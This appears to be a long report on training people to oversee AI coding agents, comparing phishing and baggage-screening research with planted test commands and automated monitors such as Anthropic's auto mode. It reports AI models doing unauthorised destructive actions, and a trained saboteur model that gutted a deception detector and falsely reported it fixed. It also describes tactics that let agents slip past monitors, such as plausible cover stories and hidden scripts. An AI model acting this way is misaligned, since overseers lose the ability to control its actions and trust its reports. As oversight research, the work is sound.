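Across the ten messages, an average of 13.8% of the untrained group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the trained groups. The difference (1.7 points before rounding) is statistically reliable but small compared with the differences between messages.

| Subject of the email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked (range of the four groups) |
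|---|---|---|
| Resetting a suspended account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| A compromised login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| A traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Over the eight rounds, 56% of staff clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then fell for the eighth, so passing a few tests did not show that someone would pass the next one.

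Staff also had to take a general online security course every year, much of it about phishing. They took it at different times, so Ho and colleagues could compare people by how recently they had finished it. People in their first month after the course clicked about as often as people who had not taken it for over a year. This comparison was not randomised, and no group had been exempt from the course. But if the course was useful and people gradually forgot it, those who had taken it recently should have clicked at least somewhat less.

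The results were weak partly because few people paid attention to the training. Staff completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. Staff completed first sessions no more often than later ones, so repetition does not seem to have tired them. Ho and colleagues think it more likely that people treat security as secondary to the task they are trying to finish.

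People who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who had received one without completing it. They may have been more careful to begin with. If completing any training were just a sign of carefulness, people who completed the page to read should also have done better than those who left it unfinished, but they did not. However, carefulness could matter more for an exercise that takes effort. Even if the exercise caused the whole difference and everyone completed it, a click rate of 12% would fall only to about 10%.

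The trial counted clicks on fake emails, but not how often people ignored or reported genuine ones. The 1.7-point difference could therefore come from better recognition of fake emails or from greater suspicion of all emails.

### Why other phishing trials found larger benefits

Earlier research was much more encouraging. In laboratory studies, people who had just been trained scored higher on security quizzes and were better at spotting phishing in a set of emails. Staff at several companies also clicked on phishing links less often over months of training.

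Some of those companies had no untrained group for comparison. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the account email in June would see clicks fall from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. Ho and colleagues point out that the strength of the messages can outweigh any effect of training. A course on agents would have the same problem if it tested people with one silent defect before training and a different one afterwards, because people in the coding-agent experiment fixed some defects nine times as often as others.

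The laboratory studies often had proper comparisons, but their volunteers had come to learn about phishing. In one, the trained groups spent 15 minutes on the material, far longer than most of the hospital's staff did. The volunteers also knew during the test that they were looking for phishing, like the players of the browser game about dangerous commands. A laboratory result can therefore show that people can learn the cues without showing that they will use them at work.

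The benefits may not last, either. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, quiz scores had returned to their earlier level four to five months after the training, and in one case after a month.

Other randomised workplace trials had results closer to the hospital's. One found no significant benefit from training. Another, which followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months, found that trained people clicked more often than untrained ones. In a later trial by the same researchers, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing future tests. Most of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded that phishing exists, and a reminder would be much cheaper to provide than a course.

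### Planted threats in airport baggage

Many airports also test screeners at work, using software that adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. This is called threat image projection. People tend to miss what they rarely see, and without these tests a screener might go years without seeing a bomb or gun.

In the system described in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), screeners see a message confirming that they have detected a planted threat, or that they have missed one if they do not respond within a set time. They also see a message when they raise an alarm about a bag with no planted threat. Somebody then has to search the bag, because the software cannot determine whether it is safe.

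Airports also use the results to judge their staff. Screeners at many European airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The average hit rate at the airport in that study was 88%, similar to the figures in earlier studies.

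That figure may overstate how well screeners would find a real weapon, because some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images. The screeners judged that 24% had visible flaws, 26% showed an implausible scene, and 34% had at least one of these problems. For instance, the weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie in the open in a tray where no smuggler would leave it. A screener who learns to spot these problems will score well on the tests without getting better at finding weapons.

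Screeners' training includes computer-based practice as well as planted threats. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need this practice both when they start and throughout their careers to reach and keep a high level of detection. Test records from one such programme show strong gains in detecting guns, knives, home-made bombs and other prohibited items. These results come mostly from working screeners, and airports often select recruits for their visual abilities. Differences between screeners and students could therefore reflect that selection as well as training, as *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* points out. Searches found no randomised comparison of screeners who worked with and without planted threats.

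Training works partly by giving screeners a memory of what threats look like, which they then compare with what is in the bag. It should therefore help most with threats that resemble the ones they saw in training. This fits the laboratory finding that practice with one rare target did little to help people find another that had seldom appeared.

An alternative is to teach people what harmless things look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items and then searched simulated bags for threats. They could search effectively, and the training improved their sensitivity. The method is meant for threats that are varied and hard to predict. Because the experiments tested only novices in a simulation, it is not yet clear how much the training would help professionals.

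### Planting failures in an agent's work

In an experiment with paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a dangerous command, a method similar to threat image projection. An employer could do this regularly with staff who oversee agents, and use the results for training as well as measurement.

How often prompts are planted would affect how people respond to real ones. Suppose Priya answers 100 permission prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, so she meets a dangerous one about every ten working days. Her employer adds two planted ones a day, which raises the share of dangerous prompts to about 2%. If she has a d′ of 2.49 and sets her criterion to be right as often as possible, she would catch 6% of dangerous prompts without the planted ones and 38% with them. With them, she would also wrongly refuse a harmless prompt about once every four days. Real people don't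 follow this rule exactly, but laboratory results suggest they would shift in the same direction. Priya would be no better at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones, and her catch rate would probably fall again if the planting stopped.

Two planted prompts a day would also give the employer 40 in a month of 20 working days. If Priya caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to notice a serious problem but not to rank colleagues whose hit rates differ slightly. An employer that set a minimum hit rate like the one for screeners would also have to count wrong refusals.

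Feedback is simple when Priya approves a harmful planted command. The software can alert her immediately and point to the clue she missed, such as the line in the agent's history that sends data to an outside address. The phishing trial suggests keeping the explanation very short, because most people will close a long one. Feedback is harder when she refuses a genuine command, because the software has no record of whether that command was safe. The employer could also plant harmless commands that look alarming, like the deletion of build output that players of the browser game often blocked. It would know the right answer to these, and could calculate d′ from her responses to the harmful and harmless planted commands.

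The tests are easy to make safe for permission prompts and harder for other work. Approving a planted command does nothing, as in Anthropic's test, but the software should then show Priya the genuine command and ask again, because she has not yet approved that one. It should also keep the planted text out of the agent's records, or the agent may act on it later. A silent defect planted in finished code is riskier, because if the reviewer misses it, the defect could reach customers or colleagues could build on it. The employer would need to plant it in a separate copy, or block the release until the software had removed it.

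The biggest risk is that overseers learn what the tests look like. A command to wipe the disk while the agent is adjusting the colours of a web page is as obvious a test as a gun lying alone in a tray. Planted prompts might also appear slightly late, arrive at regular intervals or contain commands in a style the agent never uses. If Priya can recognise them, she can refuse every one and go on approving real prompts as before. In the example above, her measured hit rate would be 100%, but she would still catch only 6% of the real dangers. An employer could check for this by mixing planted and genuine commands and asking overseers to guess which are which, much as Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate images.

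A convincing test of a hidden aim would be much harder to build than one that only replaces a line of text. The experimenters would have to invent a series of actions that were each reasonable but together served the wrong purpose, with matching explanations and files. Because each test would take so much work, overseers would see few of them.

### Which conditions for training agent oversight meets

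Across these fields, training seems to work better when the cues stay the same, feedback is prompt, practice is frequent and the class of threat is known. No experiment has varied all four conditions, so this is a judgement from comparing fields that also differ in other ways. Prompt feedback is clearly not enough by itself, since the hospital's staff got it within a second of clicking and it helped them little. Practice is not enough either. Lie-detection courses with practice examples worked no better than courses without them, perhaps because most of the cues were too weak to learn from.

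Agent oversight meets the conditions to different degrees, depending on the failure.

| Condition | Clearly destructive commands | Silent defects | A hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable cues | Mostly | Partly, if the requirements are clear | Not known |
| Prompt feedback | Yes, for planted commands | Only for planted defects | Only for staged cases |
| Frequent practice | Cheap, a few seconds each | Costly, several minutes each | Very costly, perhaps hours each |
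| Known class of threat | Yes | Partly | No |

Destructive commands are therefore the best candidate for training modelled on baggage screening. A command that deletes a disk does the same thing whichever agent proposes it, and an overseer can practise on dozens in an hour. However, the main problem may be that people don't read these commands, in which case the planted prompts could help more than the lessons, because they give people a reason to look.

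Silent defects have no fixed appearance, but reviewers could use the same method to find them. A reviewer can always ask which requirement the visible checks don't cover and try an input that would expose a fault. A course would have to teach this method across many kinds of task, then test reviewers on defects they had never seen.

Nobody yet has a reliable set of cues to teach for detecting hidden aims, and the cues could change whenever a developer retrains the agent. An agent that knew which cues its overseers had learned could also avoid showing them, as smugglers and phishers do. The targetless approach might help because it starts from what belongs in the task. If Priya knows which files a backup repair should touch, she can question any action outside that set without imagining what the agent might be planning. She would still miss an agent that pursued its aim entirely through actions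 she expected to see.

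## Overseers compared and combined with automated monitors

An employer deciding whether to train Priya should also consider what an automated monitor would catch without her. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, so the monitor makes most of the decisions that users used to make through permission prompts. Training adds little if she only learns to recognise actions the monitor would block anyway.

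### What the monitor reads

Auto mode lets an agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a monitor, a language model that allows or blocks them. Anthropic gives the monitor the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't sway the decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, leaving this material in made the monitor worse at judging overeager behaviour.

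Removing so much also hides useful evidence. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. The monitor also can't read a script that was already in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what "clean" deletes, so the same command could delete the source code and its entire history in another project. Players of the browser game also often missed attacks hidden in scripts.

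Wu and colleagues built a monitor called Caper that runs each command in a sealed environment, records what it reads, changes or tries to send, and then keeps or undoes the result. They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file, and on 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Damage occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless tasks. However, they designed both the monitor and the test. They also ran one of the existing systems, Anthropic's auto mode, with a substitute for Anthropic's own model, so the comparison doesn't show how that product would have done.

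An automated monitor doesn't tire and applies the same instructions to the five-hundredth action as to the first. But it may also repeat the same mistake each time, and if the monitor and the agent are similar models, the agent may have already made that mistake. In March, auto mode's monitor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that also works as an agent. If the agent takes "clean up old branches" as permission to delete the copies on a shared server, a monitor running on the same model could easily interpret the request the same way. Removing the agent's explanations prevents them from persuading the monitor, but the monitor may still reach the same wrong conclusion independently.

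### Where to set the threshold

The monitor in auto mode uses two response criteria, or thresholds for blocking an action. It first applies a fast filter that blocks readily, then reconsiders the flagged actions by reasoning step by step. Anthropic's figures show the effect of adding this second check.

| | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data thefts | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions |
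|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| Filter and careful check | 17% | 5.7% | 0.4% |

The careful check nearly eliminates false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. It makes the monitor more reluctant to block, but also better at telling good actions from bad, with d′ on the overeager actions rising from about 2.9 to 3.6. In 10,000 actions of which 10 are bad, the filter alone would catch about nine and raise 850 false alarms, while the full system would catch about eight and raise 40. The full system's miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

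False alarms matter even more when a person has to investigate each one. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that agents with hidden aims are likely to be rare, so even a slightly imprecise monitor would overwhelm its human reviewers. They therefore scored monitors only at false alarm rates below 20%. Over that range, their best monitors had an average hit rate of 85% to 87%, compared with 10% for flagging at random.

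A false alarm rate of 20% would still be far too high for most employers. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged task. False alarms alone would take over 33 hours of review a day at 20%, and less than two hours at 1%.

This test came closer to testing for a hidden aim than most experiments with people have. Storf and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, such as setting up cloud storage while adding a way for an outsider to take control. The monitors read the agents' actions and the results but not their reasoning. However, the researchers had told the agents what to do, and they discarded roughly half of these runs because the agent failed at its secret task. The results therefore don't show whether a monitor would notice a failed attempt.

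Monitors often missed agents that disclosed a suspicious action but described it as harmless, gave a plausible technical reason for it, or made it look like excessive helpfulness. These tactics could also fool people, as the cover story in *Coding With "Enemy"* did.

Storf and colleagues also tried to improve the monitors with practice data. Choosing the best of 15 sets of instructions helped considerably. Refining the instructions further mostly fitted the monitors to quirks of the practice cases, as can also happen when people are trained, and brought little or no gain on new cases.

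### What people added to the monitor

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the monitor and the testers judged the same clearly dangerous commands. The published figures let readers calculate how often both, only one, or neither caught a command.

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

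The monitor alone caught 937 commands (89.0%). People and the monitor together caught 943 (89.6%), so adding people raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point.

If people's misses had been unrelated to the monitor's, testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed, but they refused only six. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the commands that the monitor missed were probably harder for people too. Those commands may have looked less alarming, or their danger may have depended on information that neither the testers nor the monitor had.

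Six cases are too few to show what people are good at catching. They are consistent with people catching from about 2% to 11% of the monitor's misses. Anthropic has not published the six commands, so we can't tell whether they had anything in common. The estimate is even less certain if the experimenters reused a few commands many times, because one or two unusual commands could account for most of the difference between six and 16.

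Even the extra half-point may be too high, because the testers answered their prompts without a monitor. If a monitor had already removed 89% of the dangerous commands, the remaining ones would have been about nine times rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of things they rarely see. The testers might also have read less carefully if they knew a monitor was checking too.

The extra catches would also take a lot of time. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends five seconds on each prompt. At the rate in this experiment, people would spend over 240 hours answering about 175,000 prompts for each dangerous command they caught that the monitor had missed. They would also refuse some harmless commands, which the total catch of 943 does not reflect.

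### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's August announcement also compares manual approval with auto mode in sessions from ordinary use in May and June 2026. The company's safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A language model rated how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, agents had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The ratings don't distinguish honest errors from unauthorised or otherwise misaligned behaviour.

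The comparison has the advantage of covering real work, but the 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents in auto mode run for longer. Serious harm would then occur in about six of every 10,000 manual sessions and seven of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse despite its lower published percentage. If the systems flag manual sessions more often, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic does not report how often the systems flagged each kind of session.

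Users also chose which mode to work in, and Anthropic advised them to review high-stakes changes personally. Anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval where mistakes do the most damage, so the manual sessions could contain more serious harm even if people were better than the monitor at preventing it.

Using a model to rate the sessions could favour auto mode too. According to Anthropic, when the monitor lets a dangerous action through, it has usually identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. The rating model could make the same mistake and record the action as requested. Auto mode has already blocked most of the actions that such a model can identify as unauthorised, so the harmful ones that remain are those the rating model is most likely to miss. Manual sessions also contain harmful actions that the rating model can identify. Having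 people rate a sample of the sessions would show how much this affects the comparison, but the announcement does not report such a check.

### How the monitor did in outside tests

In a two-week trial with Anthropic, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks the monitor missed then fell from 12% to 7%.

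That figure includes attacks Anthropic had already seen. Apollo also kept a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. On that set, the improved monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on that set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%, which would mean most of the improvement transferred to new attacks. But Anthropic does not give the false alarm rate before and after, so the monitor may also have become more likely to block actions in general.

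In another outside test, which Anthropic commissioned, none of the planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a monitor, so the test shows little about what the monitor adds.

An independent test of unauthorised actions had a very different result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the 128 routine maintenance requests in their test, AmPermBench, such as cancelling "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the system also held other jobs with similar names. An action counted as unsafe if it affected anything the user had not authorised. The agent took 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%).

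The scope of the test explains part of the gap between this miss rate and the 11% in Anthropic's experiment. In 51 of the 115 misses, the agent had edited a file inside the project, which auto mode never checks. Ji and colleagues used such files to stand in for a job scheduler or cloud storage, so editing one could count as deleting stored data. In many real projects, the agent would have to run a command to delete that data, and the monitor would check the command, but some projects do keep important settings in their own files. The monitor missed 64 of the 91 actions it did check (70.3%).

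Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how each study defined a risky action. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas Ji and colleagues used ordinary commands that were wrong only because of what they affected. The monitor blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions it checked and 31.9% of the safe ones (a d′ of about −0.1), so overall it showed no ability to tell what the user had authorised. This figure combines four kinds of task, and in one of them the agent retried blocked commands, which inflated the number of false alarms. Another Claude model judged which actions were safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

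The monitor has also changed since Ji and colleagues tested it in April. For example, Anthropic says the monitor now receives information about unsaved work before deciding whether the agent may discard it. How much these changes would improve its results on AmPermBench is unknown. The agent in the test was Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had said the monitor also used, so shared blind spots may have contributed to the misses. Testing a monitor built on another company's model would help show whether they did.

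Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the two studies tested different work. The monitor's miss rate varies with the kind of failure.

| Failures tested | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 11% | Not reported |
| Artificial attacks, improved monitor (Apollo) | 7% | Not reported |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic, March) | 17% | 0.4%, on separate ordinary actions |
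| Unauthorised targets, checked actions only (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Unauthorised targets, including file edits (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% | 19.8% |

### What a person may know that the monitor doesn't

The monitor's difficulty with permission suggests that people could be most useful for judging whether an action was authorised. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) knows whether that includes overwriting the project's shared history, while the monitor has to infer it from a few words. In Yan's experiment, people who approved an assistant's actions one by one recognised many unauthorised actions, although these were easier to understand than the ones in AmPermBench.

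People have also helped to catch misaligned models in an audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic in which the auditor had to identify which of five models the company had trained to sabotage its work. The company had trained three of them to do so. One of the three, when asked to repair a program that looks for signs of deception in AI output, emptied the program's list of signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

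An automated agent first tested the five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts, each with a score and a summary. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results. He classified all five correctly, and gave each of the three saboteurs a more than 97% chance of being one.

Without Bowman, the agent's overall report and average scores identified only one of the three. The agent had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of results, many of which showed other odd behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, so the agent was good at finding suspicious cases but he was better at judging what they meant together.

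This audit was much easier than overseeing an agent live. Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage, most of the models were saboteurs, and nothing they did during the audit could cause harm. Anthropic had not trained them to hide their sabotage from an auditor. The auditing agent would also have identified all three saboteurs without help if the two harmless models had behaved as well as the models Anthropic releases. This shows that a person can make a decisive contribution, but one auditor and five models are too few to show how often that happens. The result also doesn't show whether the necessary skill is rare, because no auditor with less experience tried the same task.

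### Combining people's answers with an AI's

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and AI do better together on a wider range of problems, including factual questions, long documents and deception. Over 420 people without special expertise took part. On the 952 test items, the AI (GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025) was right 68.9% of the time and the participants' majority answer 49.9%. Using each side's confidence to choose between their answers raised accuracy to 69.3%. The gain was about four items, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

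People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so always choosing the correct answer when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the three sets of deception tasks, its confidence was no use in deciding which answers to hand over to a person.

One of these sets was SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a monitor can recognise an agent secretly carrying out a harmful task. People got 42.2% right and the AI 57.8%. People tended to spot warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at finding sabotage within routine technical operations. A monitor and a person could therefore complement each other in principle, provided the person sees the right cases.

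Showing people the AI's suggestions didn't solve this problem. On items where the AI was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from people adopting correct suggestions rather than rejecting false ones.

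Xu and colleagues also had the AI divide each problem into smaller questions and pass the uncertain ones to people. This helped with some factual problems but not with deception. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI would send people questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the speaker was being deceptive. People can't contribute their judgement if the software that selects their questions leaves out the relevant one.

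### Where to use a person's attention

Having a person read every action is a poor use of their time when an automated monitor is already checking, at least if people review actions the way Anthropic's testers did. They would have to answer an enormous number of prompts for each problem they caught that the monitor had missed.

Reviewing only the actions that the monitor flags takes much less time, and bad actions are more common among them. At auto mode's March rates, if 10 in 10,000 actions were bad, about one in six flagged actions would be bad. But if the monitor has already blocked the flagged actions, the reviewer can only release them or leave them blocked. Releasing actions corrects false alarms but may let some dangerous ones through, and the reviewer can't catch bad actions that the monitor allowed.

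To catch more, the person would have to see actions that the monitor rates as only slightly suspicious. Suppose Priya replaces auto mode's careful check and reviews everything the fast filter flags. She would read about 860 actions, nine of them bad. With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, she would catch between seven and eight bad actions and wrongly refuse about 42 harmless ones. The careful check would catch about eight and wrongly block 40, without taking any of her time. She would need a hit rate of about 89% to catch as many. That would be difficult, because the harmless actions she sees would be the ones that look most alarming.

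Auto mode brings the user back only after repeated blocks. By then something has probably gone wrong with either the agent or the monitor, and the user may not have followed the work. Bainbridge warned of the same problem in industrial plants, where operators suddenly have to take over from automation.

Reviewing plans is a more promising use of a person's attention than reviewing individual commands, since users already reject plans far more often. A detailed plan could also help the monitor, which often makes mistakes because it has too little evidence of what the user permitted. If a user approves a plan that names the files the agent may delete, the monitor can check each deletion against that list. None of these studies tested this arrangement, and it would fail if the plan were vague or if the agent did something harmful that appeared to fit the plan.

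The remaining option is to ask a person only before steps that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, publishing data or deleting the only copy of a file. These decisions would be few and a mistake could do serious harm, so careful reading is easier to justify. Ji and colleagues similarly suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of blocking them. Software such as Caper, which can undo an agent's changes, would further reduce the number of irreversible steps.

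However, something has to identify the irreversible steps first. If the monitor doesn't flag that `make clean` will delete the source code, Priya won't be asked about it. A person who sees only plans and important steps would also miss a long series of small, individually harmless actions that serve a hidden aim. Reviewing the most suspicious records after the agent has finished, as Bowman did, could help with those, but any harm would already have occurred.

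None of these arrangements shows how much the monitor is missing. Priya could check a random sample of the actions it allows, but in the example only about two of the 9,950 allowed actions would be bad, so she would have to read nearly 6,000 on average to find one. Planting failures would measure the monitor's misses much faster, but only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant.

### What the comparison leaves unknown about training

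Anthropic compared its monitor with people who had not been trained for the task. The result is a reason to prefer the monitor to untrained people answering routine prompts, but it doesn't show how trained people would do, alone or with the monitor.

A better hit rate might not help much if people learn to catch what the monitor already catches. If a course doubled both the testers' hit rate, to 27%, and the number of the monitor's misses they caught, from six to 12, the combined total would rise only from 89.6% to 90.1%. If a different course taught people only to catch 40% of the monitor's misses, the combined total would be 93.4%. The second course would be far more useful, even though people who took it would still have a low overall hit rate.

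A course like this would focus on what the monitor is known to miss, such as commands that run hidden scripts, changes to files it doesn't check, and actions the user never authorised. The course would need revising whenever the developer improved the monitor.

A trial could test this by using commands that the monitor is known to allow. By the same formula as before, detecting a rise in people's hit rate from 5% to 20% on those commands would take about 70 people per group. If the experimenters instead drew commands at random from a set like Anthropic's, the monitor would miss only 11% of them, and the trial would need about 660 people per group. The experimenters should also keep the monitor running and tell people it is there, because trained people may check less carefully when they expect it to catch most of the dangerous commands.
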